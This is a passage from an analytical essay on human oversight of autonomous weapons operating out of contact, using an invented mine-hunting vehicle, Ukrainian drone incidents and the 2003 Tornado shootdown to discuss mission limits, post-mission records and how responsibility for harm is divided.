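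The planner also has to decide what state the machine will be in when its authority ends. If the vehicle attaches a charge with a one-hour timer in the last minutes of its ten-hour approval, the charge will explode after that approval expires. She can prevent this by forbidding the vehicle to attach charges after the ninth hour.

### Reporting by exception

A machine that reports by exception sends a message only when the mission departs from the plan. The rescue vehicle imagined by Hepworth and colleagues does this when it notifies its commander of a long detour. Reporting by exception saves battery power, gives an enemy fewer signals to detect, and spares the crew hundreds of routine messages.

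The drawback is that silence can mean that all is well or that the message failed. Suppose 10% of missions run into something the commander would want to know about, and 60% of messages get through. If she hears nothing, the chance of trouble falls from 10% to 4.3%. If only 10% of messages get through, silence lowers the chance only to 9.1%, so she has learned almost nothing. The crew must never take silence to mean that the channel contains no mines.

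One remedy is for the vehicle to send a short "still working" signal at agreed times, so that a missing signal alerts the crew. Another is for the ship to renew the vehicle's authority with a brief signal every hour. If the vehicle doesn't receive it, the charges switch off. The acoustic link could carry this signal, but an enemy could disarm the vehicle by jamming the link. A navy might accept that risk in a mine hunt, where the search can continue without charges, but not in a system that defends a ship's crew against missiles.

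### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

The vehicle can check some of its approved operating conditions, such as depth and current strength, against its own measurements. Its software can also compare new sonar images with the training images and raise an alarm when they look very different.

It would also help if the vehicle counted the contacts it flags as mines. At the setting that flags about 36 of every 1,000 contacts, it should flag three or four of the first 100. If it flags 15, the probability of that by chance is less than 1 in 100,000, assuming the contacts are independent. The seabed may be unfamiliar, or the vehicle may have come across scattered wreckage. In either case, it should switch off its charges and keep recording.

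A problem that hides mines is much harder to notice. If mud makes every mine look like a rock, the vehicle flags nothing. But working software would also flag none of the first 100 contacts about one time in 40, so a lack of flags doesn't reliably distinguish failing software from an unusually clean stretch of seabed. The crew could place a few dummy mines at known positions and have the vehicle stop the mission if it doesn't find them.

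*Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020) calculates the positions from which a machine could avoid every path another moving object might take, even if it never saw that object again. The machine must always stay within those positions, because it can't know when its sensors will fail. A comparable rule for the mine hunt would let the vehicle start a fuse only if no boat could reach the danger area before the explosion, so that a microphone failure a second later wouldn't put a boat at risk.

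The mathematical guarantee holds only if the machine detects the loss immediately, which the paper describes as very challenging in practice. A dead microphone is fairly easy to detect, but one that still picks up large ships while missing small boats could go unnoticed for the whole mission.

A safety filter overrides the main software when it is about to do something dangerous, but *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that safety can still fail when neither the software nor the filter models a condition, such as an icy road. If the same team forgot about life rafts in both, the filter wouldn't catch the mistake. The review also describes a learning system that didn't learn robust behaviour because the filter kept hiding its mistakes. Testers should therefore also run the main software in simulation with the filter switched off.

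Software that keeps learning after launch can move outside the conditions it was approved for, even if the sea stays the same. The researcher Ayeza Areej argues in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, that certification means less for such a system once it meets conditions that the tests didn't include. An enemy can also feed it misleading data through camouflage and deception. For a machine out of contact, the obvious precaution is to freeze the software before launch and let it learn from the recordings after the machine returns, when people can test the new version.

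Limits that don't depend on recognising a problem still work when the vehicle fails to notice one. Suppose it strays onto a seabed where it flags 15% of contacts as mines. Over 1,000 contacts it would set off 150 charges, but a cap of 40 would stop it after about 270 contacts. Forty detonations are still too many, but the cap limits the number even though nobody foresaw the problem.

### Jamming and workload in Ukraine

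The war in Ukraine shows why armed forces come to rely on machines that work without a communications link. Ukraine loses about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to jamming, according to an estimate by the British think tank RUSI cited in Qubit. In 2023, pilots who steered by the drone's camera hit their targets 40 to 60% of the time in good conditions. By mid-2024, their hit rate in heavily jammed sectors had fallen below 20 to 30%.

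Qubit concludes that the real solution is to give up the link and let the machine decide alone, but its own evidence is less clear-cut. Since spring 2024, Russia has used drones controlled through an optical fibre that unwinds behind them for up to 20 kilometres, and radio jamming doesn't affect them. Qubit calls the fibre a dead end because it can cost $500, often more than the drone, adds weight, and has led Ukrainian forces back to Russian launch sites. These drawbacks are serious, especially for the people at the launch site, but they don't make it impossible to keep a person in control. An armed force that gives up the link has decided that the drawbacks are too great.

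Human approval can also lose its value while the communications link still works. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still have to validate the targets. At the maximum rate, ten analysts each working 40 hours a week would have two minutes per target. The article also reports that front-line units are at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week.

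These figures suggest that rubber stamping is likely, but they don't measure it. To measure it, somebody would have to slip known errors into the list and count how many the analysts approved. The Cipher Brief says that observers have already seen rubber stamping in other conflicts, including Gaza, but it gives no error rates for Ukraine.

Requiring a person to approve every action would sometimes lead to deaths. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without human approval for each interception, and the article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more casualties. This argument is good when a machine attacks other machines in the air, although debris can still fall on people. It is much weaker for ground targets, where civilians may be nearby and an attacker can often wait.

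The Cipher Brief recommends that armed forces state, for each type of mission, where humans take part and what speed or safety the forces give up by involving them. Planners should also ask whether those people will have the time and images to make a real decision. If not, planners should prepare the orders as carefully as they would for a machine that nobody can reach.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

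Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who founded the company Aero Center, said that drones without any communication link had killed people. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He said that in 2024 ten small drones flew to an area of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, searched it and attacked what their software recognised. Nobody could watch or intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

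Kokhanovskyy wasn't present at the test. *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news report from Головне в Україні, explains that a Ukrainian unit carried it out. *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал, notes that nobody has published video of the attack or other direct evidence of what the drones did. Ukrainian military officials didn't answer New Scientist's questions about the incident, according to Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

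Some coverage nevertheless treated the deaths as established. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the manufacturer "confirmed" them, but rightly adds "if true". Kokhanovskyy is well placed to know about such a test, but he also wants looser rules and is building an autonomous system to intercept drones, so he has a reason to present the technology as effective.

Even if his account is accurate, the inspection could show that two soldiers were dead but not necessarily which weapon had killed them, since the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. It also couldn't establish whether either man had been wounded or trying to surrender when a drone found him. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw, but the only known results from ten drones are two soldiers and a truck. Without recordings, nobody can tell what the other drones attacked or missed.

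Before the drones killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, people had chosen the area and the time and launched them with instructions to attack everything they recognised there, accepting that anyone the software found could die. The description of the deaths in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) as happening "at the sole discretion of an AI" leaves out these decisions. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) makes a similar point about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had selected a category of target, not a victim. The people who launched the drones near Bakhmut had also selected a category, which was almost anything in the area.

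Whether this decision was defensible depends partly on how recently someone had checked the area for civilians, which isn't publicly known. The flight there took about ten minutes, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. At the rate of 0.05 arrivals per hour used above, the chance that a civilian arrived during the flight would be under 1%. If the check was recent and the search short, the ageing of that information was probably a minor problem.

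Surrender is a bigger problem because a soldier can put his hands up in a second, and planners cannot know in advance whether he will, whatever area or time they choose. A pilot watching video might see him surrender and turn away. The drones could spare him only if their software recognised surrender and their orders made an exception for it, which an order to destroy everything does not. Restricting the drones to empty vehicles would have reduced the danger, if they could tell which vehicles were empty.

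Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method more widely because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment had no part in the test, also told Главком that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. His statement is about his own unit in 2026, so it is not evidence of what another unit did two years earlier. According to Kokhanovskyy, officials are discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. If officials relax it, they should at least require each mission to have an expiry time, a recent check for civilians and a recording that somebody can examine afterwards.

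## Reviewing the mission afterwards

An investigator reviewing the mine hunt cannot ask a pilot what she saw, so he can only compare what people approved before launch with what the vehicle stored while it was away. The quality of the review therefore depends on which records people decided to keep.

### What the record must contain

| Item | Location | What the investigator can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
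| Software version | Ship and vehicle | Whether the vehicle ran the version that testers had examined |
| Each setting, who chose it and why | Ship | Whether anyone chose the threshold or the supplier's default applied |
| Orders as approved and as loaded | Ship and vehicle | Whether a conversion changed their meaning |
| Raw sonar images and sound, with the software's estimates | Vehicle | Whether the sensors or the software went wrong |
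| Every check of a constraint, including those that passed | Vehicle | Whether the vehicle listened for boats, and with what result |
| Times of messages sent and received | Ship and vehicle | When contact ended, and whether an order failed to arrive |

Some items have to be in both the crew's log and the vehicle's log so that reviewers can compare them. If a recall order appears in the crew's log but not the vehicle's, the link failed, and if it appears in neither, nobody sent it.

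Storage is not a serious obstacle. At one megabyte each, images of 1,000 contacts take up one gigabyte, and ten hours of uncompressed sound from one microphone take up about seven.

The vehicle also has to record the contacts it left alone, because the missed mines are among them. With setting B in the earlier example, it dismisses about 964 contacts, 4 of which are mines. If the navy sends a second vehicle with a camera to inspect 100 of them at random, it has only about a 36% chance of finding at least one of those mines. The navy would do better to inspect the contacts just below the threshold first, then add a random sample in case the software mistook some mines for ordinary rocks.

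### One entry, three possible mistakes

Suppose an explosion injures a fisherman whose boat was drifting 600 metres away with its engine off. Divers find that the vehicle had blown up an old pipe. This is the invented entry for that contact:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Time since launch | 7 h 42 min |
| Last message from the ship | 5 h 10 min |
| Software | Version 4.2, as approved |
| Estimated probability of a mine | 31% |
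| Threshold | 25%, chosen by the commander from M = 100, F = 20 and H = 10 |
| Microphone self-test | Passed at 7 h 40 min |
| Vessel check | No engine heard within 1 km |
| Order applied | "Set off the charge if you detect no vessel within 1 km" |

The investigator replays the stored sound to look for a sensor error. If he can hear an engine that the software failed to report, the designers have a detection fault to fix. Here there was no engine to hear, so the microphone worked within its limits.

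The mistake is more likely to be in the order. The designers' handover document warned that the vehicle doesn't detect boats with their engines off, yet the planner relied on the vehicle's detection check to protect those boats. If the designers had left out the warning, most of the criticism would fall on them instead of the planner.

The threshold is harder to judge. Blowing up a pipe at a probability of 31% doesn't show that the 25% threshold was wrong, since about seven in ten such contacts are harmless and the commander had accepted that. But she estimated H, the expected harm to bystanders, on the assumption that the vessel check would catch nearly every boat. In water full of drifting boats, H might be 40. The threshold would then be (20 + 40)/(20 + 100), or 50%, and the vehicle would have left the pipe alone. The commander set the threshold too low because she was wrong about the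 microphone, not because she cared too little about fishermen.

The investigator should also check whether the software's estimates were well calibrated across many missions. If they weren't, changing the threshold would only hide the problem.

A better sensor, a higher threshold or a different order would each have prevented this injury. The investigator therefore also has to establish what each person knew before launch, or could easily have found out.

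### When the vehicle is lost or its software can't explain itself

If a mine destroys the vehicle, the navy still has the settings, the orders and the reasons for them, provided it kept copies on the ship. The navy can then show that the commander accepted a 20% miss rate, but not whether the vehicle found a particular mine.

The vehicle could transmit a short summary of each decision, so that a record survives if the vehicle is lost. The contact number, the estimate, the result of the vessel check and the action fit into about 20 bytes. The vehicle could send 1,000 of these summaries in 16 seconds at 10 kilobits per second, or in about four and a half hours at 10 bits per second. The planner has to weigh the value of this evidence against the battery power needed to send it and the risk that an enemy detects the signal.

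Capture is worse in one respect, because the navy loses the record to the enemy. Ukrainian researchers who dismantle Russian weapons told The Kyiv Independent that they look for weaknesses and help develop countermeasures (*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*). A navy therefore has good reason to encrypt the vehicle's record and keep the key ashore. But encryption would also prevent the other side from using the record to investigate the deaths of its own civilians.

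Even a complete record may not explain why the software mistook a pipe for a mine. The software calculates its estimate from many numbers adjusted during training, and few if any of them correspond to a reason a person would give. The investigator can rerun the same version on the stored image with parts of it covered. If the estimate drops from 31% to 8% when he covers the object's shadow, the shadow affected the estimate. He needs to test many images to find out whether the software would treat other shadows the same way.

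A reviewer can't reproduce a decision if the version of the software that made it no longer exists. Software that keeps learning after launch would have to save a copy of itself, or every change it made, for anyone to reproduce a decision from the eighth hour of a mission.

### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

A review of the mission depends on arrangements that people made long before it. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and colleagues proposed a way to map these arrangements in 2021, called the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. It divides oversight into three phases (before, during and after deployment) and three layers. Roughly, the governance layer concerns institutions and their rules, the socio-technical layer concerns people working with the machine, and the technical layer concerns the machine itself. Applied to the mine hunt, it might look like this:

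| Layer | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Legal review and approved operating conditions | Almost nothing | Independent inquiry |
| Socio-technical | The commander chooses the threshold | The crew answers a few short messages | Planner, crew and investigator go through the record |
| Technical | Tests of the sonar software | Vessel checks and time limits | Replay of the stored images and sound |

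The middle column shows little human involvement because the vehicle is out of contact. Similarly, two Dutch government advisory bodies defined an autonomous weapon in 2015 as one that people deploy on the understanding that an attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". If people can't intervene during the mission, they have to oversee it through the preparation and the review.

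*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis, examines whether the framework would help the Royal Netherlands Army. It draws on three policy documents and eleven interviews with military staff in operational, legal and technical roles. It describes an army whose culture is deeply rooted in the law of war and clear lines of responsibility, but identifies three weaknesses that autonomous weapons would expose. Thorough legal reviews before use may not be feasible. The army would delegate targeting decisions to weapons that can't reliably meet the law's requirements. Accountability would also erode in the reviews after an attack.

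Schipper concludes that the framework is useful for finding gaps but doesn't prescribe how to close them. This also seems true of the mine hunt. The table shows that somebody should replay the stored sound, but not who should do it or what should happen if the supplier refuses access.

The thesis also considers the Glassbox Framework, a complementary approach that translates abstract values into behaviour people can observe and audit. For example, "protect boat crews" becomes "set off no charge within one kilometre of a detected vessel", which an investigator can check from the record without understanding the software. Schipper found the approach more limited for distinction, proportionality and necessity, which require judgement as well as measurement.

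Eleven interviews in one army can reveal problems but not how common they are. They also provide no direct evidence of how well reviewing an isolated weapon's mission would work. According to Schipper, nobody had applied the oversight framework in a practical military setting before this study.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. Investigators found that the battery's crew, which was largely isolated, had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

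The public summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. The table combines some of them.

| Area | What the inquiry found |
| --- | --- |
| Classification criteria | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land |
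| Identification equipment | The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded one set of codes |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay and lacked a full picture of the airspace |
| Training and doctrine | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms |
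| Rules of engagement | The rules for self-defence weren't robust enough to protect friendly aircraft |
| Routes and instructions | The return route didn't allow for the batteries' positions, and instructions about flying without a transponder were misleading |

The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, but people launched the missile. The case still closely parallels a machine out of contact, because the crew depended on criteria and rules that others had written in advance and couldn't easily check the result with anyone else.

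The crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds Cummings gives for Patriot crews in that war. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A working transponder would also have prevented the attack. As in the invented mine hunt, more than one change could have saved the victims.

The inquiry's evidence on the transponder shows why a record should include successful checks. A British unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault with the Tornado, but investigators found no firm evidence that its transponder had answered any signal during the mission. The head of RAF Strike Command then recommended that every aircraft complete a positive check with a control authority after take-off, so that nobody treats the lack of a reported fault as a pass.

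US Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was charged or disciplined. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed its rules, but also criticised the rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The American account is a brief news report, so the full investigation may have gone further.

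An inquiry can identify the right cause but have no authority over the people who could fix it. The British could improve the Tornado's cockpit warning, but the US Army controlled the Patriot's criteria. The published recommendations on those criteria were only to send the Americans the full report and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* published an account in August, based on information from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the people who examined the wreckage. According to The Insider's summary, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software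 then chose a target by itself. Investigators think it was looking for propane tanks. The drone exploded after failing to get around a building.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the grounds for calling the drone autonomous. They differ in strength.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | The drone could have followed a programmed route to a fixed point |
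| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics | The drone could process images on board | The computer might have been used only for navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by camera | How it chose a target |
| Code for recognising types of object | Developers had trained the software to find and attack them | Whether it selected one on this flight |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explicitly makes the point about a programmed route. The computer is also weak evidence. *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile* reports that when Ukraine's military intelligence found the same model of computer in a Russian missile, it said only that this "may indicate" artificial intelligence. The code is the best evidence, and investigators could read it because it was unencrypted.

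Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that the readable modules came from this attack and from intact test drones. But the reporters saw the remains of two other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in the article. The public link between the code and the fatal drone therefore depends on Ukrainian officials' account. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but that doesn't establish how the drone used it.

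Some reports left out important qualifications. Rzeczpospolita quotes Kateryna Bondar of the research institute CSIS as saying this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed, but The Insider and Tom's Hardware omit the condition. The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones* says the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was "horrified by reports" of the deaths, but he didn't announce a UN finding. Reuters couldn't independently verify the reports, according to Головне в Україні.

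Nobody was probably steering the drone by radio at the end, and it is plausible that the drone could select its own target, but it is unconfirmed whether it did so on this flight. Even if it did, that choice may have had little effect on who died, because the drone hit a building on the way. A drone programmed to hit a fixed point could have struck the same wall. The people who sent explosives to a petrol station in a city had already put everyone nearby at risk.

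Ukraine has the wreckage, but any orders, settings and test results are in Russia. In the Tornado case, British and American investigators shared information openly, and the British had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both sides. Enemies rarely share information this way, so an outside investigator may recover a weapon's software without learning who approved its use.

### Changing thresholds, training and orders

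An investigator who finds a bad order should have the planner correct it before the next launch. In the mine hunt, the planner could forbid charges wherever boats drift with their nets down. She should then rehearse the new orders, and the testers should add a drifting boat to every later trial. Vehicles already out of contact won't receive the correction, which is another reason to set their authority to expire early.

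Judging a threshold usually takes more evidence. The earlier example assumed a 1 in 500 chance of injury per detonation. Over ten missions with 36 detonations each, that averages 0.7 injuries, so a single injury is unsurprising. The chance of three or more is only about 4%, so a navy that saw three should doubt the assumption. It shouldn't wait for three injuries, since shore radar could show how often a boat was inside the safe distance when a charge went off, including when nobody was hurt.

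Before the commander approves a higher threshold, she should see how many more mines the vehicle would miss.

Crews should train on the mistakes that reviews uncover. A Patriot crew could practise with friendly aircraft whose transponders are dead, and a mine-hunting crew with a vehicle that reports clear water while a silent boat drifts past. Each change needs a named person to make it and a deadline. Until the change is made, the mine-hunting vehicle can search without carrying explosive charges.

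Reviews need to be quick when the enemy adapts. Researchers interviewed by The Kyiv Independent estimated that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. If the enemy is already laying a different type of mine, a review of a mine hunt can't wait a year for a final report.

Better reviews protect civilians only if the people who act on them want to. Russian forces may also be learning from Zaporizhzhia. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told *The New York Times* that the Russians were looking for errors and would correct them, according to Rzeczpospolita. They might teach the drone to avoid buildings but still send it to petrol stations.

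### What gets in the way

Armed forces have a good reason to keep some findings secret. If a navy publishes its threshold and the images its software dismisses, an enemy can design mines to resemble those images. But the navy can give the full record to investigators who have security clearance and don't report to the commander. Public summaries contain much less. The British ministry writes them in non-technical language for general readers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary*, so the public can learn that the Patriot's criteria were too broad without learning what they were. The ministry also withheld further details about the Tornado because both families asked it to, as the Ministry of Defence's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003) explains.

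Hindsight distorts reviews even when investigators have all the records. Once they know that a fisherman was hurt, a 25% threshold looks reckless to them, although they might have approved it before the mission. One remedy is to give another officer the records from before launch, mixed with those from uneventful missions, and ask her to judge the decisions without knowing the results. This would also catch bad decisions that happened to cause no harm.

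Suppliers have commercial reasons to resist a review of the mission. A log may reveal how their software works, and a finding against the software may lose them the next contract. The navy should therefore secure access to raw records, old software versions and the tools to read them before it buys the vehicle, because it will have much less bargaining power after an accident.

Forces that investigate themselves may protect their own people, or stop once they have shown that everyone followed the rules. Self-investigation can still be candid, as when the RAF criticised its own equipment and instructions in the Tornado inquiry. But other inquiries may be less candid, and people harmed by a force have little reason to trust a review that only the force can check. In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), the security strategist Matthew Rosenquist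 calls for international agreements that include authority to investigate incidents. Investigators would need orders and settings as well as wreckage, and a state at war is unlikely to hand those over voluntarily. Individual states could start by giving an independent body the right to open any mission record after a civilian death, without the commander's permission.

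## Dividing responsibility for harm

After a charge injures a fisherman, an investigator can establish what each person in the mine hunt knew and did. People who agree on those facts can still disagree about who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has at least four meanings. Suppose the planner took the search area from an official chart containing an error that no planner could have noticed.

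- She helped cause the injury, because the fisherman would have been safe if she had drawn the area elsewhere.
- She isn't blameworthy, because she did nothing wrong.
- She still has to answer for her decision by explaining it to an inquiry and, through the inquiry, to the fisherman.
- She doesn't owe him compensation, but the navy may, even if nobody who works there is to blame.

Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) distinguish several responsibility gaps in a similar way. They read the original argument for a gap as mainly about blame. Even if nobody is to blame, somebody may still have to explain the harm or pay compensation for it.

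### Machines that nobody could predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which sets out how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for what the machine does within that specification, and the manufacturer for what it does outside it.
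3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so no manual can specify it and neither party can predict it.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias also thinks people won't give up such machines, so he wants morality and law to find some way of dealing with the gap.

The third step doesn't apply to the mine-hunting vehicle if the navy freezes its software before launch, but another of Matthias's reasons does. When a machine acts where its creator can't observe it, as a missile's targeting system does, the creator can't step in and may not learn of a fault until much later.

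In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes each way, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. This is very close to the case of a vehicle on a slow acoustic link. Matthias says nobody is responsible for such an accident and society as a whole bears the loss. That seems right for the rover, because the loss falls on the people who chose to send it. But the fisherman had no say in the mine hunt, and he may not even belong to the society that would share the loss.

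The argument also depends on what a person has to be able to predict. Matthias writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. That standard is too strict, because a factory owner who knows that his chemical will poison one neighbour in a thousand can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know which one. Similarly, a commander who has seen the vehicle's error rates knows roughly how many harmless objects it will blow up, though not which ones, and she can be held responsible for accepting that number.

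Matthias's case of a cancer detector shows the same problem. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms in healthy patients. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the machine's limits, because the programmer had moved the errors to where they do less harm. The programmer may well deserve no blame, but he chose that balance, and a patient who went through needless treatment can reasonably ask him why.

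### Sparrow's case against killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap to argue against deploying certain weapons at all. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime.

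Sparrow starts from the moral premise that people may fight a war only if they can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. He then considers three candidates for this responsibility.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they told the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle takes responsibility. If the machine truly makes its own choices, the programmers are no more to blame for them than parents are for what their adult children do.

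The commanding officer accepts a risk when she launches the machine, as she does when she fires artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but becomes unfair as machines become more autonomous, because the officer's orders have less influence on which targets the machine selects.

That leaves the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can punish only what can suffer. He concludes that nobody is responsible, so it would be wrong to use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders don't fully control them, but not enough to be held responsible for what they do.

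His concession about artillery is relevant to the mine-hunting vehicle because the vehicle follows fixed software and orders. This makes it much more like a shell that may land off target than like an aircraft that forms its own reasons for killing prisoners.

Even for the aircraft, Sparrow concludes too quickly that an officer who couldn't predict what it would do isn't responsible for it. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground is to blame for the harm it does because he knew it was unpredictable. Parents are a poor comparison, since they have to let their children go at some point, while an officer can keep the aircraft on the ground.

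Sparrow could reply that the officer is then guilty only of recklessness, and that nobody answers for the killing itself because she never decided to kill prisoners. This is true, but the same holds for a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian. We blame him for driving drunk and don't look for someone else to convict of murder. The case is harder if the officer had excellent evidence that the machine was safe, because then nobody may be to blame. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. So his conclusion depends on how often people would blamelessly launch a machine that then did something terrible, and a thought experiment can't settle that.

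Schieman rejects the argument more directly. He regards the weapon as a sophisticated tool that deserves neither praise nor blame, and thinks our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for a wrongful killing.

Refusing to use a machine can also be wrong. According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the Pentagon security studies institute DKI APCSS, a commander who keeps to a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise system is available accepts avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety". The warning is fair, but the passage also describes the new system as "less proven", so a commander who turns it down usually doesn't know that it would have saved anyone.

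### Many hands and moral crumple zones

Several people can contribute to an accident without any of them doing much wrong. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Sometimes one person was clearly at fault, but outsiders can't find out who. In other cases, each person made a small mistake that would have been harmless on its own.

Sharing a task can also make the harm more likely. Suppose five people independently check the orders, and each overlooks a certain mistake one time in five. All five overlook it about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). If each relaxes because four colleagues are also checking, and now overlooks it three times in five, all five overlook it about once in 13 times (0.6⁵), which is 243 times as often.

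One person's blame for a harm doesn't reduce another's. If the developer and the commander both knew that the vehicle couldn't detect drifting boats, each is fully to blame for ignoring it. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) concludes that no single actor can definitively be responsible when machine, developers and operators share the decision, but this doesn't follow from their sharing it. Compensation does have to be divided, since the fisherman should receive the price of his boat only once.

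In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that armed forces already distribute responsibility through the chain of command. A general is responsible for the plan, a captain for how her ship carries it out, and a minister for the policy behind both. The same system can cover autonomous weapons, with their creators and their military and civilian superiors each answering for their own part.

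Schulzke's answer suits a machine out of contact, because all of these people act before launch. But it depends on how tasks were assigned. If nobody had the job of checking the threshold, we can't tell from the hierarchy who should have checked it. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) proposes assessing accountability across the whole system of people and machines, since errors usually come in linked series. That is a good way to investigate an accident, but a finding that "the system" failed gives the fisherman nobody to question. The inquiry also needs to identify who was responsible for each error in the series.

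People can also make the opposite mistake and blame one person for everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The operator closest to the accident absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, protecting the technology and the firms behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the crew lost control.

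When a machine has an accident after hours out of contact, no operator is close to the event, so blame tends to fall on the last person who handled the machine or signed a form. In the mine hunt, this might be a sailor who lowered the vehicle into the water, or a commander who approved settings she had no time to check.

### Signing for whatever happens

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he overlooked a solution. A person of high military or political standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for everything a group of autonomous machines does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. That person would need no causal link to the harm apart from the agreement, and would receive the prestige of the office in return. They claim only that someone could fairly be held responsible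 for the machines' actions, and don't endorse using the machines.

Making an official responsible in this way could create a scapegoat. Champagne and Tonkens reply that a scapegoat has no choice, while their official gives informed consent. The official also has high standing, whereas people in a moral crumple zone are often junior.

An official who consents in advance to take responsibility for a machine can promise to face an inquiry, resign or pay compensation, and is then bound by that promise. But signing a form can't make anyone blameworthy, just as someone who agrees to take the blame for tomorrow's weather has done nothing wrong if it rains. The official may also be unable to give a victim's relatives what Sparrow thinks they are owed, because someone who signed for a thousand machines may have no idea why one of them killed a particular person. And if the supplier and the planner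 know that the official will take the blame, they have less reason to be careful.

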